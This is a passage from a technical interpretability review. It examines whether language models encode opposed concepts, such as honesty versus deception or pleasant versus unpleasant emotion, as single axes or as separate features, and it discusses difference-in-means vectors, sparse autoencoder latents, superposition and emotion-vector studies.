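| Center both on their common mean | -1 | -1 | -1 |
| Subtract one shared neutral average | +0.17 | -0.23 | -0.50 |
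| Subtract separate neutral averages | 0 | -0.40 | -0.67 |
| Separate averages, divided by the ceiling | 0 | -0.60 | -1 |

A cosine of -0.5 could come from exact opposites measured with a noisy baseline, or from traits that are only half opposed. Readers can't tell which without the split-half figures. The correction also becomes unreliable when the ceiling is low. At a ceiling of 0.2, a chance error of 0.05 in the measured cosine becomes an error of 0.25 in the corrected one.

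Splitting the texts removes random error, but not systematic differences. If all the neutral texts are recipes and all the others are conversations, every vector will partly represent conversation, and more data won't change that. The best protection is to write a neutral version of each text, as Reblitz-Richardson did, with similar length, grammar and topic. Repeating the test with a different kind of neutral text would show how much the answer depends on that choice.

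The cosine between two concepts also depends on the method used to find their directions. Reblitz-Richardson measured directions for six areas of morality both as differences in means and as the weights of trained probes. The two directions for the same area had a cosine of only about 0.7. At the model's first layer, the average cosine between different moral areas was 0.41 with differences in means and 0.22 with probes. Researchers should therefore compare the cosine of a supposed pair of opposites with cosines for synonyms and unrelated traits measured the same way.

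Few studies report a noise ceiling. Reblitz-Richardson came close by resampling the 32 training pairs for each area 200 times and comparing each new direction with the original. The average cosine was about 0.74 to 0.80 in the first six layers and mostly above 0.8 in later layers. Directions from two independent samples would probably agree less, because every resample reuses texts that produced the original direction.

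### Honesty and dishonesty at -0.52

Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, report one of the few published cosines between a trait and its named opposite. They compared vectors for 13 traits and found a cosine of about -0.52 between honesty and dishonesty, and 0.76 between deception and dishonesty. The way they extracted the vectors doesn't support the conclusion that honesty and dishonesty are partly opposed and partly independent.

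For each trait, Ghasemi and colleagues used five positive and five negative system prompts, which are instructions placed before the user's question. One positive prompt for deception asks the model to mislead, omit key facts or give false answers, and the matching negative prompt asks it to be "completely honest and transparent". They recorded activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model started to answer, then subtracted the negative activations from the positive ones and averaged over many questions. The published cosines are averages over two points in every layer.

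The honesty vector is therefore honest prompts minus their opposites, and the dishonesty vector is dishonest prompts minus their opposites. If both vectors used the same prompts with the positive and negative sets swapped, the cosine would be exactly -1 whether or not the model represents the two traits independently. The gap between -1 and -0.52 has to come from differences between the two sets of prompts, and it can't measure how independent the traits are because each vector already contains both.

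Deception and dishonesty are near-synonyms, yet the similarity between their vectors is only 0.76. If different wording alone lowers the figure that much, a full reversal would produce about -0.76, and -0.52 is about two-thirds of that. This is only a rough guide, because dishonesty covers some things that deception doesn't, such as theft.

The vectors may also reflect what the model had been told to do rather than honesty in its own statements, because they were measured after it had read an instruction to be honest or dishonest but before it had written anything. Averaging over all layers can hide large differences between them. For a related set of conversational tones, Ghasemi and colleagues found that the same pair could be nearly orthogonal at one layer and strongly opposed at another.

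The tones also show that an answer can have two traits whose vectors are opposed. In one layer of Llama 3.2 3B, "concise" and "expert" had a cosine of -0.45. The prompts help explain the negative cosine, since the opposite of "concise" was an expansive answer with extensive background, and the "expert" prompt included an instruction to cite research. But when Ghasemi and colleagues steered toward both traits, the average rating for conciseness rose from 5.75 to 6.38 out of 10, and the rating for expertise rose from 7.50 to 7.69.

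### Traits that psychologists chose to be independent

The choice of traits can also affect the answer. *Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design* (2025) compares three sets of traits in three model families. Two sets are established personality frameworks, the Big Five (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and the Myers–Briggs types, and the third is an ad hoc collection.

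The comparison uses effective rank, which estimates how many separate directions a set of vectors covers. It reaches its maximum when the vectors are all orthogonal and have equal weight. The two established frameworks scored 97% to 99% of that maximum, and the ad hoc collection scored 85%. The paper concludes that independence comes mainly from how people designed the framework rather than from the model.

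The high scores show that extraversion is nearly orthogonal to traits such as conscientiousness, which is roughly what psychologists wanted when they built the Big Five. They are little evidence about whether a trait and its opposite are independent, because extraversion and introversion share one entry in the Big Five and the usual subtraction gives them a single vector.

Effective rank can also miss opposites in a longer list of vectors. If ten vectors have equal length, with eight orthogonal to all the others and two exact opposites, a common entropy-based formula gives an effective rank of about 87% of the maximum. A score in the eighties could therefore come from a few strong oppositions or from many weak overlaps.

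Other results on the Big Five seem to conflict with the finding that the trait directions are nearly orthogonal. *Activation-Space Persona* (Bhandari, 2026) found that personality traits occupy a "low-rank shared subspace", and *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites work by Bhandari and colleagues as evidence that the steering directions depend on each other. Part of the disagreement may be a matter of wording, since five orthogonal vectors span only five dimensions out of thousands, which is also a low-rank subspace. Differences in prompts and baselines could explain some of the remaining disagreement.

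The 2025 study also made the vectors exactly orthogonal by subtracting from each one any remaining overlap with the vectors processed before it. The models' behavior hardly changed, so even a well-measured cosine may not predict how two traits interact when a model responds.

### When a trait and its opposite share a label

Some studies put both poles in one class from the start. Reblitz-Richardson's study uses a single probe for each of six areas of morality, such as care/harm, fairness/cheating and loyalty/betrayal, to separate that area's sentences from neutral ones. In their earlier paper, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues subtracted a neutral average from the average of both poles because they wanted to steer toward political content in general, rather than toward the left or the right.

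A direction that separates a combined class of care and harm from neutral text shows whether a text concerns the subject, but not which side it is on. If care and harm were exact opposites around neutral and equally common in the data, their average would coincide with neutral, and no linear probe could separate the combined class from neutral text. Reblitz-Richardson's probes were almost perfectly accurate, so either care and harm share something that neutral text lacks, or most sentences in the combined class came from one side. Results from the combined class can't show which explanation is right, but labeling care and harm separately would be an easy way to find out.

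### An axis from nine emotions

Radwan (2026), in *Nine Emotion Centroids*, finds a direction without choosing two poles. The method averages the activations from about 50 short passages for each of nine categories: anger, disgust, fear, sadness, amusement, joy, inspiration, tenderness and neutral. It then centers the nine averages on their common mean and takes their first principal component, the direction along which they spread out most.

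In Llama 3 8B, this direction tracked valence, though nobody had labeled any passage as positive or negative. A randomly chosen positive sentence scored higher than a randomly chosen negative one 77% of the time, compared with 83% for a classifier trained on 6,920 labeled sentences. Ablating the direction reduced sentiment classification accuracy by 5.5 to 37.2 percentage points across three models, while ablating random directions reduced it by less than one point on average.

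The method's first component isn't always valence. In recordings of human brain activity, it put joy and fear on the same side, which suggests it tracked arousal. Radwan had to use positive and negative labels to find a valence axis in those recordings. So valence wasn't guaranteed to come first in the language models.

Radwan also reports that the axis is nearly orthogonal to directions from contrasting word pairs, with an average absolute cosine of 0.038. This is weak evidence that contrast pairs miss the model's real valence axis, because the comparison covered about 100 categorical concepts and there is little reason for pleasantness to align with a contrast such as singular and plural. Comparing the axis with the difference in means between positive and negative text in the same model would be more useful.

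A strong first component also doesn't show that pleasant and unpleasant are two ends of one feature. Suppose they were fully independent, with the four pleasant emotions at (1,0), the four unpleasant ones at (0,1) and neutral at (0,0). The first principal component of these nine points would be the contrast direction (1,-1), which would account for 90% of their variance. The other 10% would come almost entirely from neutral lying off the line that joins the pleasant and unpleasant emotions. That offset is the evidence for independence, and a method that keeps only the first component discards it.

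## Does a sparse autoencoder give a pair of opposites one feature or two?

A difference in means can only find traits that a researcher has chosen and labeled, while a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns thousands of directions from unlabeled activations. The most common kinds of SAE would split a single honesty–deception axis into two directions. Finding one direction for "honest" and another for "deceptive" in an SAE's dictionary therefore doesn't show that the model represents the two independently.

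### How an SAE rewrites an activation

An SAE is a small network that researchers train on the activations of one layer while leaving the language model unchanged. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, write its two steps as

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

In the first step, the encoder takes the dot product of the activation x with one vector per latent and adds an offset to each result. It then applies a function σ that sets most of the results to zero. The resulting numbers, f, are the latents' strengths. In the second step, the decoder multiplies each strength by another vector belonging to that latent, adds up the products, and adds a bias, b_dec, that is the same for every token. The sum, x̂, approximates x. Training favors close approximations that use few latents at a time.

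Each latent therefore has an encoder vector, which works like the probe vectors of Garg and colleagues, and a decoder vector, which works like their representation vectors. A dictionary usually has many more latents than an activation has numbers. In *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, for example, Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with up to 32,768 latents on activations of 2,048 numbers. When no latent is active, x̂ equals the bias, so the bias is the SAE's own baseline.

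### Why most SAEs need two latents for one axis

The choice of σ determines whether strengths can be negative. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, compare three common choices (ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK) with their own, AbsTopK. Suppose the encoder gives four latents the values 3, 0.4, -5 and 1 before σ is applied.

| Function | Rule | Strengths |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Set negative results to zero | 3, 0.4, 0, 1 |
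| JumpReLU (threshold 0.5) | Set results below the threshold to zero | 3, 0, 0, 1 |
| TopK (k = 2) | Keep the two highest results, unless they are negative | 3, 0, 0, 1 |
| AbsTopK (k = 2) | Keep the two results farthest from zero, with their signs | 3, 0, -5, 0 |

The first three functions discard the -5, even though it is the farthest from zero. Zhu and colleagues show that each of the three solves a problem with two separate parts: a penalty or limit that keeps few latents active, and a rule that no strength can be negative. Without that rule, an SAE can keep the -5 and still be sparse.

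A non-negative SAE needs two latents to represent both ends of an axis, because a latent's strength cannot be negative. Suppose honest text lies at +2d from the bias and deceptive text at -2d, where d is a direction of length one. A latent with decoder vector d can represent the honest text with a strength of 2, but it would need a strength of -2 for the deceptive text. The SAE therefore needs a second latent, with decoder vector -d, to represent the deceptive text. Anyone who labels latents by the texts that activate them would then find an "honest" latent and a "deceptive" latent, just as they would if the traits were independent.

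The decoder vectors are more informative than the labels. They point in opposite directions if the latents split one axis, and are at right angles if the traits are orthogonal. When the decoder vectors are d and -d, there is also little benefit in activating both latents together. Strengths of 3 and 1 produce 3d - d = 2d, but strengths of 2 and 0 produce the same vector with half the total activation. Because one of the two latents is always zero, their correlation is well short of -1. It is about -0.47 on a balanced, normally distributed axis, as with one-sided happiness and sadness scales.

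### When one latent is enough

A non-negative SAE can sometimes represent both ends of an axis with one latent, because the bias can represent one of the ends. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) shows when this is the best arrangement for data that varies along a single line.

If training penalizes total strength and the SAE must reproduce every activation almost exactly, a token at position x on the line needs a strength equal to its distance from the bias. The table shows the average of this strength for two sets of text and three bias positions.

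| Text | Bias at -1 | Bias at 0 | Bias at +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% at -1, 40% at +1 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 10% at -1, 80% at 0, 10% at +1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

In the first row, the best bias is -1. All the other text is on one side of it, so one latent is enough. In the second row, the best bias is 0, with text on both sides, so the SAE needs two antipodal latents. The best bias is always the median, so one latent is enough if more than half of the text is at one extreme, and two are optimal otherwise. Dorrell proved that a third latent is never needed in this setting, and simulations gave the same result.

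This result makes a missing latent hard to interpret. If a model represents honesty and deception on one axis and most text sits at the honest end, an SAE may learn a deception latent and no honesty latent. It would learn the same single latent if deception were an independent trait that is usually absent. If most text is neutral, with some on each side, the SAE should learn an antipodal pair of latents from a single axis.

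Dorrell's theory describes an ideal dictionary, in which every latent has the best possible strength, whereas a real encoder has to calculate strengths with a simple formula. The theory also becomes more complicated in more than one dimension. If latents are plentiful, the best dictionary has one for each ray, which is a straight line outward from the bias with data on it. When Dorrell trained an SAE with 30 latents on points arranged in a cross, only four became active, one for each arm.

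Rays also complicate the search for coactivation. In the earlier example of independent traits, the misleading salesman is at (1,1). Representing him with the honesty and deception latents takes a total strength of 2, while a third latent pointing at (1,1) takes only √2 (about 1.41). A large enough SAE may therefore learn a "misleading truths" latent and leave the other two inactive on that text. If the honesty and deception latents never fire together, they might look like opposites even though the traits are independent.

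A related problem, feature absorption, can keep a latent from firing even when its concept is present. In Dorrell's example, a latent for words starting with S doesn't fire on "short" because a more specific latent covers that word. Similarly, a general deception latent might not fire on white lies or flattery if the dictionary has a latent for each.

### Why a model might store opposites on one line

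The SAE isn't the only possible source of antipodal vectors, since the model itself may store two features in opposite directions to save space. The standard illustration is a small network that Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022 to study superposition, the storage of more features than there are dimensions. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, rebuilt it from scratch. The network compresses a list of feature strengths x into a shorter list h and then tries to recover x:

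h = Wx

x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Suppose there are two features but h is a single number. With weights of 1 and -1 and no offset, h = x₁ - x₂. The network's two outputs are h and -h, with negative values replaced by zero.

| Honesty (x₁) | Deception (x₂) | Stored number (h) | Recovered honesty | Recovered deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | -0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
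| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One number is enough to recover both features exactly if they never occur together. When both are active, they partly or wholly cancel. Recovering them requires the ReLU, because a linear probe can't separate features that point in exactly opposite directions.

The error caused by the cancellation depends on how often the features are on together. Suppose each feature is on with probability p, both are on with probability q, and their strengths when on are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1.

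1. When only one feature is on, there is no error.
2. When both are on, each output is wrong by the smaller of the two strengths. The square of that number averages 1/6, so the two squared errors add up to 1/3 on average.
3. The average loss from sharing is therefore q/3.
4. The alternative is to store one feature perfectly and always guess the average for the other. The loss is then the other feature's variance, p/3 - p²/4.

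If each feature is on 5% of the time, independently of the other, the probability q that both are on is 0.0025. Sharing a line then adds about 0.0008 to the error, while dropping a feature adds about 0.016, or 19 times as much. If both features are always on, sharing a line adds 1/3 and dropping one feature adds only 1/12. A network with too few dimensions should therefore put features on the same line if they rarely occur together.

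Opposites such as hot and cold fit that description, but so do unrelated topics such as bread recipes and divorce law. Bal trained the network to represent 32 features in eight dimensions, with each feature off 95% of the time, independently of the others. It stored 22 features and dropped ten. Two pairs of the stored features pointed in almost exactly opposite directions, with cosines of -0.9998 and -0.9999. The features were random numbers with no meaning, so two features can point in opposite directions without being opposite in meaning.

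Sharing also depends on how scarce dimensions are. When Bal gave the network as many dimensions as features, no features overlapped. With half as many dimensions, the fraction of features that didn't overlap with others was 100% when every feature was always on, 26% when each was off 30% of the time, and zero when each was off at least 80% of the time.

For honesty and deception, the argument could support either one shared line or two separate ones. Sentences that are true but misleading are probably rare in ordinary text, which favors a shared line. But in a novel, a truthful narrator may report a character's lie, and a model may need to represent both honesty and deception at the same token. If a model stored the two on one line only to save space, that line would be no better than a single honesty–deception axis at showing that both were present.

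### Antipodal latents in real models

While studying dense latents, which are active on more than 10% of tokens, Sun and colleagues found many antipodal pairs in SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 2B. To measure how close each latent came to having an opposite, they compared it with every other latent, multiplied the cosine similarity of the two encoder vectors by that of the two decoder vectors, and took the highest product. A pair with cosines of -0.95 and -0.96 scores 0.91. Two nearly identical latents would also score highly, but they didn't find any.

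Most dense latents, particularly those active on more than 30% of tokens, had an antipodality score above 0.9. Latents that were active more often had higher scores, and the pattern also held in GPT-2 and in JumpReLU and TopK SAEs. This fits Dorrell's theory, in which a quantity that is nearly always present splits at its median into two latents, each active at most half the time. Dorrell also notes that the pairs disappear in SAEs that allow negative strengths. The split therefore seems to come from the SAE.

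The dense latents' directions seem to come from the model. Sun and colleagues removed these directions from the activations and trained a new SAE on what remained. It learned almost no dense latents. Removing the directions of an equal number of less active latents didn't have this effect.

Few of these pairs look like opposites in meaning. Some track a token's position in a sentence or paragraph, some track the first letter of the next word, and others track how uncertain the model is about what comes next. One pair separates nouns, verbs and other content words from words such as "the" and "in". Sun and colleagues could explain less than half of the dense latents.

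Another group of pairs seems to change meaning from text to text. The two latents of one pair tracked "casino facts" and "looking for a buyer" in one passage, and "healthcare" and "press conference" in another. Neither pair of topics is a pair of opposites. Sun and colleagues steered the model toward each latent and asked a language model which latent's examples the continuation resembled. For this pair, the answer was unclear 4% of the time when the examples came from the same passage and 71% of the time when they came from other passages, so a label based on one passage would have been wrong elsewhere.

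The low scores of rarer latents may be more relevant to behavioral traits, since deception is presumably absent from most text. If rare traits commonly formed axes with neutral text in the middle, they should produce antipodal pairs too. The relative shortage of such pairs is weak evidence that rare traits don't commonly form such axes. The evidence is weak because a large dictionary may split each end of an axis into narrower latents, such as medical honesty and legal deception, that don't point in exactly opposite directions.

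### SAEs that allow negative strengths

If non-negative SAEs split an axis in two, allowing negative strengths might bring the opposites together in one latent. Zhu and colleagues trained AbsTopK SAEs, which allow negative strengths, on four models, including Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B. Their main example is a latent that was positive for "man" and negative for "woman" in otherwise identical sentences. It shows that one latent can represent both ends of a contrast, but not how often this happens.

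They also tested how well each kind of SAE could remove a misleading association, such as the one between gender and profession in short biographies. They trained a classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses, then ablated selected latents to make it rely less on gender. AbsTopK scored higher than TopK and JumpReLU in all eight combinations of model and layer, for example 0.35 against 0.26 and 0.28 in layer 18 of Qwen3-4B. We would expect this if one AbsTopK latent covers both genders. But AbsTopK also generally reconstructs activations more accurately, which could explain some of the difference, and Wieciech and colleagues mention a 2026 audit that cast doubt on the reliability of this measure.

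The only behavioral test in *AbsTopK* used HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, with higher scores meaning safer responses. Steering with an AbsTopK latent raised Qwen3-4B's score from 17.0 to 81.3, compared with 79.1 for JumpReLU, 78.2 for TopK and 80.6 for a difference in means. AbsTopK beat the other SAEs in all four combinations of model and layer, but the difference in means beat AbsTopK in three of them. A signed latent is therefore useful for making a model safer, but Zhu and colleagues didn't measure the effect of steering the other way, so these results don't establish that its negative side represents the opposite behavior.

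### What shares a signed latent?

Wieciech and colleagues did examine both sides, using a sign-aware SAE in which each latent is off within a range around zero, positive above it and negative below it. If every feature belonged to an antipodal pair, such an SAE would need only half as many latents as a non-negative one. In Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B, sign-aware SAEs with 16,384 latents reconstructed activations about as well as non-negative SAEs with 32,768. Between 4% and 77% of the latents made substantial use of both signs, depending on the model, the kind of activation and the size of the SAE.

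To check whether these models contain thousands of bipolar axes, Wieciech and colleagues sampled 150 latents that used both signs. For each latent, two language model judges read 12 passages that activated the positive side and 12 that activated the negative side, without labels showing which side was positive. The judges described each side and then classified how the two were related.

The judges reached a consensus on 135 latents and agreed that the two sides were opposites in only two of them, or 1.5%. One of the clearer cases contrasted concrete, countable nouns with abstract plurals. In most cases the two sides were unrelated, and the rate was about the same as for sides that the researchers had paired at random.

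| What the judges compared | Judged unrelated |
|---|---|
| Two signs of one latent, sign-aware SAE | 64% |
| Two signs of one latent, AbsTopK | 59% |
| Two nearly antipodal latents, non-negative SAE | 63% |
| Two sides paired at random | 65% |

Both judges classified all four clear test cases correctly, so they could recognize obvious opposites. But they agreed only moderately, and both found the two sides at least partly interpretable for just 36% of the latents. Some pairs may have looked unrelated only because the latents were hard to interpret.

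Even so, a shared latent is poor evidence that two concepts are opposites, probably for the same reason as in the toy model. Training favors giving one latent to two features that rarely occur together, and most such pairs are unrelated rather than opposite. Wieciech and colleagues had hoped to find contrasts such as "pressure too high" and "pressure too low", but they point out that the training objective doesn't reward pairings for making sense to people.

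This doesn't show that true opposites have separate latents. Even if only 1% of 16,384 latents held real opposites, they could still cover about 160 pairs. In the audit, Wieciech and colleagues checked how many shared latents hold opposites. To find out how many opposites, such as honesty and deception, share a latent, they would have had to start from a list of opposites and find the latents for each, which they didn't do.

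They also pushed each latent to a strongly positive and then a strongly negative strength, and compared the resulting changes in next-token probabilities on a scale where 1 means exact opposites and -1 means identical. The sign-aware latents averaged 0.83. Random directions scored between -0.35 and -0.49, because a push either way mostly disrupted the model. A sign-aware latent can therefore have opposite effects in its two directions even if the concepts at its ends are unrelated, so steering away from one concept may push the model toward an unrelated one.

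Pairs of nearly antipodal latents from the non-negative SAEs scored between -0.38 and -0.71 on the same test, and Wieciech and colleagues conclude that such a pair doesn't form one axis. But if the decoder vectors were exact opposites, activating one latent and then the other would add the same vectors as pushing a signed latent in both directions. The negative scores therefore suggest that the matched pairs weren't very close to antipodal, or that the sizes of the pushes differed.

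### When one latent gets credit for two features

Researchers often count a feature as found by an SAE if some latent's decoder vector has a high cosine similarity with it, ignoring the sign. Bal shows how this test can fail for antipodal pairs, using an SAE with 128 latents trained on the toy network. All 22 stored features passed, each with a latent whose absolute cosine similarity was above 0.90, but two of the matched latents never fired in 500 samples containing the feature they were matched to.

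Both failures came from antipodal pairs. Latent 78 pointed along feature 1 and fired every time that feature was present. Feature 8 pointed in almost exactly the opposite direction, so latent 78 was also its closest match by absolute cosine, at 0.9997. But latent 78 could not represent feature 8, because that would have required a negative strength and the SAE allowed only positive ones. The same thing happened with features 0 and 5. In a real model, a researcher who relied on absolute cosine could conclude that an SAE represents both honesty and deception when the latent responds only to honesty.

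Such a latent can't detect the missing feature, and ablating it has no effect because its strength is already zero. It can still work for steering. Across five antipodal pairs, Bal found that pushing the latent in the negative direction raised the missing feature 143 to 310 times as much as it moved the other features on average. A latent that can steer a model toward a trait therefore may not be able to monitor that trait.

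There is much less evidence from real models. Bal applied the audit to 83 concepts in an SAE for GPT-2 small. Only seven concepts had a closely matching feature, and one of those features never fired.

Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, use a different design that deliberately makes the two ends indistinguishable. They build latents from the square of an activation's component along a direction, so components of 3 and -3 both give 9. If honesty and deception were opposite ends of an axis, the simplest latent of this type would respond equally to both, so it could show that a text involved one of them but not which.

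### Applying the tests to behavioral traits

The HarmBench scores are the only measure of model behavior in these studies. The gender results concern a simple contrast between two categories, and the dense pairs concern features such as position and word type. Wieciech and colleagues sampled latents without regard to topic, and Bal's toy features have no topic. Claims about how an SAE would divide honesty and deception are therefore predictions from theory and simpler cases.

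The predictions in the table are specific enough to test. They are based on the assumptions that the SAEs are close to Dorrell's ideal and that each trait has only one form.

| How the model represents the traits | Non-negative SAE | Signed SAE | Text with both traits equally strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One axis, most text neutral | Two antipodal latents | One latent, both signs | Neither end is active |
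| One axis, most text honest | One latent, for deception | One latent, one sign | The deception latent is active, but weakly |
| Two traits at a right angle, most text neutral | Two latents at a right angle | Two latents | Both latents are active, or a third one is |

Counting latents isn't enough to identify the right row. A non-negative SAE has two latents in both the first and third rows, and a single deception latent could also mean that deception is independent and the model has no honesty feature. The angle between the decoder vectors distinguishes the first row from the third, if the researcher keeps the sign of the cosine and checks that each latent fires on its own trait.

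Researchers can also test text that shows both traits, but they should look for new latents as well as the two they already know, because the SAE may have a separate latent for the combination. Repeating the test on SAEs with smaller dictionaries would help, because they have fewer latents and are less likely to use one for the combination.

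## Do models have one general axis from good to bad?

Concepts such as honesty and deception could look like opposites merely because one is good and the other bad. If a model placed everything on one scale from good to bad, honesty would be at the same end as kindness and joy, and deception at the other end with cruelty and grief. The most detailed evidence on whether such a scale exists comes from emotion, because researchers can compare a model's emotion vectors with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is.

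### The main direction among 171 emotions

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from their employer, Anthropic. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, 12 on each of 100 topics. The stories had to convey the emotion through actions, dialogue and setting, without naming it or using a direct synonym. The researchers then built a vector for each emotion in three steps:

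1. Average the activations within each story from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
2. Average these over all the stories for one emotion, and subtract the average over all 171 emotions.
3. Remove the directions along which activations vary most on neutral conversations, enough of them to account for half of that variation.

The resulting vectors respond to meaning as well as wording. When a user reported feeling great after taking Tylenol, the "terrified" reading in late layers was higher for a dose of 8,000 mg than for 1,000 mg, though the rest of the message was identical. Sofroniew and colleagues stress that such readings don't imply that the model feels anything.

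Vectors for emotions of opposite valence, such as joy and sadness, had negative cosine similarities. The first principal component accounted for 26% of the variance and correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of pleasantness for the 45 emotions that had them. The second accounted for 15% and correlated at 0.66 with ratings of arousal.

This looks like a single axis from good to bad, but the second step could produce much of it, because subtracting a common average can make unrelated traits look opposed. This can happen even with 171 emotions if they fall into two large groups. Suppose there are equal numbers of pleasant and unpleasant emotions. All the pleasant ones share a component of length 1, all the unpleasant ones share another at a right angle to it, and each emotion also has its own part with squared length 0.5. The subtraction then changes the cosine between a pleasant and an unpleasant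 emotion from 0 to about -0.5. The third step doesn't correct this, because it deletes some directions without moving the zero point to neutral text.

The first component also leaves 74% of the variance unexplained, so two emotions can differ a great deal without differing in valence. Emotions with opposite valence can also occur together. The "loving" reading was elevated just before the model's reply to each of 12 emotional messages, including messages about loss and danger, which also raised "sad" and "afraid". A valence axis could still exist alongside these emotions' own components, with the pleasant and unpleasant contributions partly canceling on it.

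Models also seem to have at least two such axes. Sofroniew and colleagues used dialogues to extract one set of vectors for the current speaker's emotions and another for the other party's. The vectors were arranged in nearly the same way within each set, but the two vectors for the same emotion were almost orthogonal. A model can therefore represent a happy speaker addressing a sad listener without averaging the two emotions.

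### What "not happy" does to the happiness reading

The same paper tests negation by comparing messages in which a user feels some emotion with messages in which the user does not. At the emotion word, readings in early layers were similarly positive for both. By the late layers, the reading had dropped to near zero for the negated messages but stayed strongly positive for the others.

The negated reading resembled the absence of the emotion. It would have been strongly negative if the model handled "not" by flipping the emotion's sign. This is surprising because "not happy" usually implies displeasure, which gives some reason to expect a reading below zero.

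The result doesn't rule out a bipolar axis, though. Neutral text lies at the midpoint of such an axis, and a person who isn't happy may be in a neutral mood. Reading the "sad" vector on the same messages would be a useful check. If the sadness reading rose while the happiness reading stayed at zero, one couldn't be the negative of the other. A reading of zero shows that an emotion is absent only if neutral text reads near zero on that vector, so it would also help to confirm this for both vectors.

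A direction built by comparing the instructions "be deceptive" and "do not be deceptive" may measure deception against its absence, even if the researcher intended to measure it against honesty.

### Is neutral text between the good and bad emotions?

As in the honesty and deception example, the position of neutral text is more informative than the contrast between the poles. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) included a neutral category when they mapped emotions in Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. They asked each model to classify the emotion in Reddit comments, then trained a simple classifier to separate the activations for each pair of emotions. The more accurate the classifier, the farther apart they placed the pair on a two-dimensional map.

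The emotions formed a V, with neutral roughly at the point, pleasant emotions along one arm and unpleasant emotions along the other. If they had formed a single straight axis, neutral would have been on the line between the pleasant and unpleasant emotions.

Human ratings of emotions form a similar V, because strongly pleasant and strongly unpleasant feelings both tend to be more arousing than neutral ones. The V is evidence that these emotions differ in more than valence, but it fits both a bipolar valence axis plus arousal and separate features for pleasant and unpleasant. Psychologists had the same problem with questionnaire data, where rotating the axes by 45 degrees converted one description into the other.

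The angle itself is also weak evidence. Gemma's classifiers were over 90% accurate on average, which leaves little room for distances to differ. Its 20 emotions effectively spread over about 17 dimensions, so a two-dimensional map omits most of the structure. Choi and Weber also used only the comments that each model had classified correctly, which were about 19% of all comments for Gemma and 14% for Mistral.

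### Replications in open models

Sofroniew and colleagues studied a single closed model, but other researchers have found a similar valence axis in open ones. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) applied the same method to the base version of Google's Gemma 2 27B, which has not been trained as an assistant. The first component accounted for 26.7% of the variance and correlated at 0.72 with human valence ratings. The axis therefore doesn't depend on training a model to be helpful or harmless.

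Much of the apparent axis from good to bad may come from vocabulary. Before the first layer, a model looks up a fixed vector for each token, regardless of context. Hollowell averaged these vectors over each story and found a correlation of 0.48 for valence, compared with 0.18 for arousal. Stories about joy use different words from stories about grief, so some of what looks like a judgment of good and bad may just reflect which words tend to appear together.

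*The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) extended the work to six Gemma 2 models, a base and an instruction-tuned version at each of three sizes.

| Gemma 2 size | Variance on first component, base | Variance on first component, tuned | Correlation with valence, base | Correlation with valence, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 31.6% | 31.9% | 0.71 | 0.76 |
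| 9B | 29.8% | 29.2% | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| 27B | 26.7% | 27.3% | 0.72 | 0.77 |

The axis tracks valence about equally well at every model size, but it accounts for less of the difference between emotions in larger models. Hollowell had predicted the reverse. The larger models separated the 171 emotions about as well as the small ones, so they seem to spread the same distinctions over more directions. Size may not be the cause, because Google trained the two smaller models to imitate a larger one and the 27B model from scratch. If the trend continues in bigger models, a single good–bad score would summarize the differences between emotions less and less well.

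van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, examined two models from different developers, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, with only nine stories per emotion. The correlation between the first component and valence peaked at 0.76 in Apertus and 0.83 in Gemma, close to the figure for Claude. The two models reached these peaks at very different depths. In Apertus, the correlation was near zero for the first half of the network and then rose sharply. In Gemma, it peaked at layer 13 or 16 of 42, depending on which model had written the stories, and with one set of stories it was near zero by layer 18.

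van der Ben and colleagues also compared the valence direction at different layers of the same model. With stories that Apertus had written, no two layers of Apertus had directions with a cosine similarity above 0.49, ignoring sign. The small number of stories probably accounts for some of this, since noisy estimates of the same direction would also disagree. But the overall arrangement of emotions stayed similar across Gemma's layers even where the valence correlation disappeared. So "the valence axis" isn't one fixed direction that runs through a whole model, and a direction that a researcher finds at one layer may not work at another.

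### Does bad news register earlier than good news?

Processing good and bad at different stages would be another kind of evidence that a model has separate features for them. *Negative Before Positive* (Venkatesh, 2026) reports this in three small models, Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B. The experiment used matched messages in which, for example, a user had been accepted to a PhD program, had been rejected from it, or had received an email about it.

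Venkatesh ran each model on the neutral message and copied in activations from one layer of its run on the good or bad version, a method called activation patching. Venkatesh measured the effect by comparing the probabilities the model gave to next words such as "congratulations" and "wonderful" with those it gave to words such as "okay", "noted" and "sorry". Activations from the good version had their largest effect 53% to 66% of the way through the network, and those from the bad version 14% to 27%. Venkatesh concludes that positive and negative valence are distinct processes rather than two ends of one axis.

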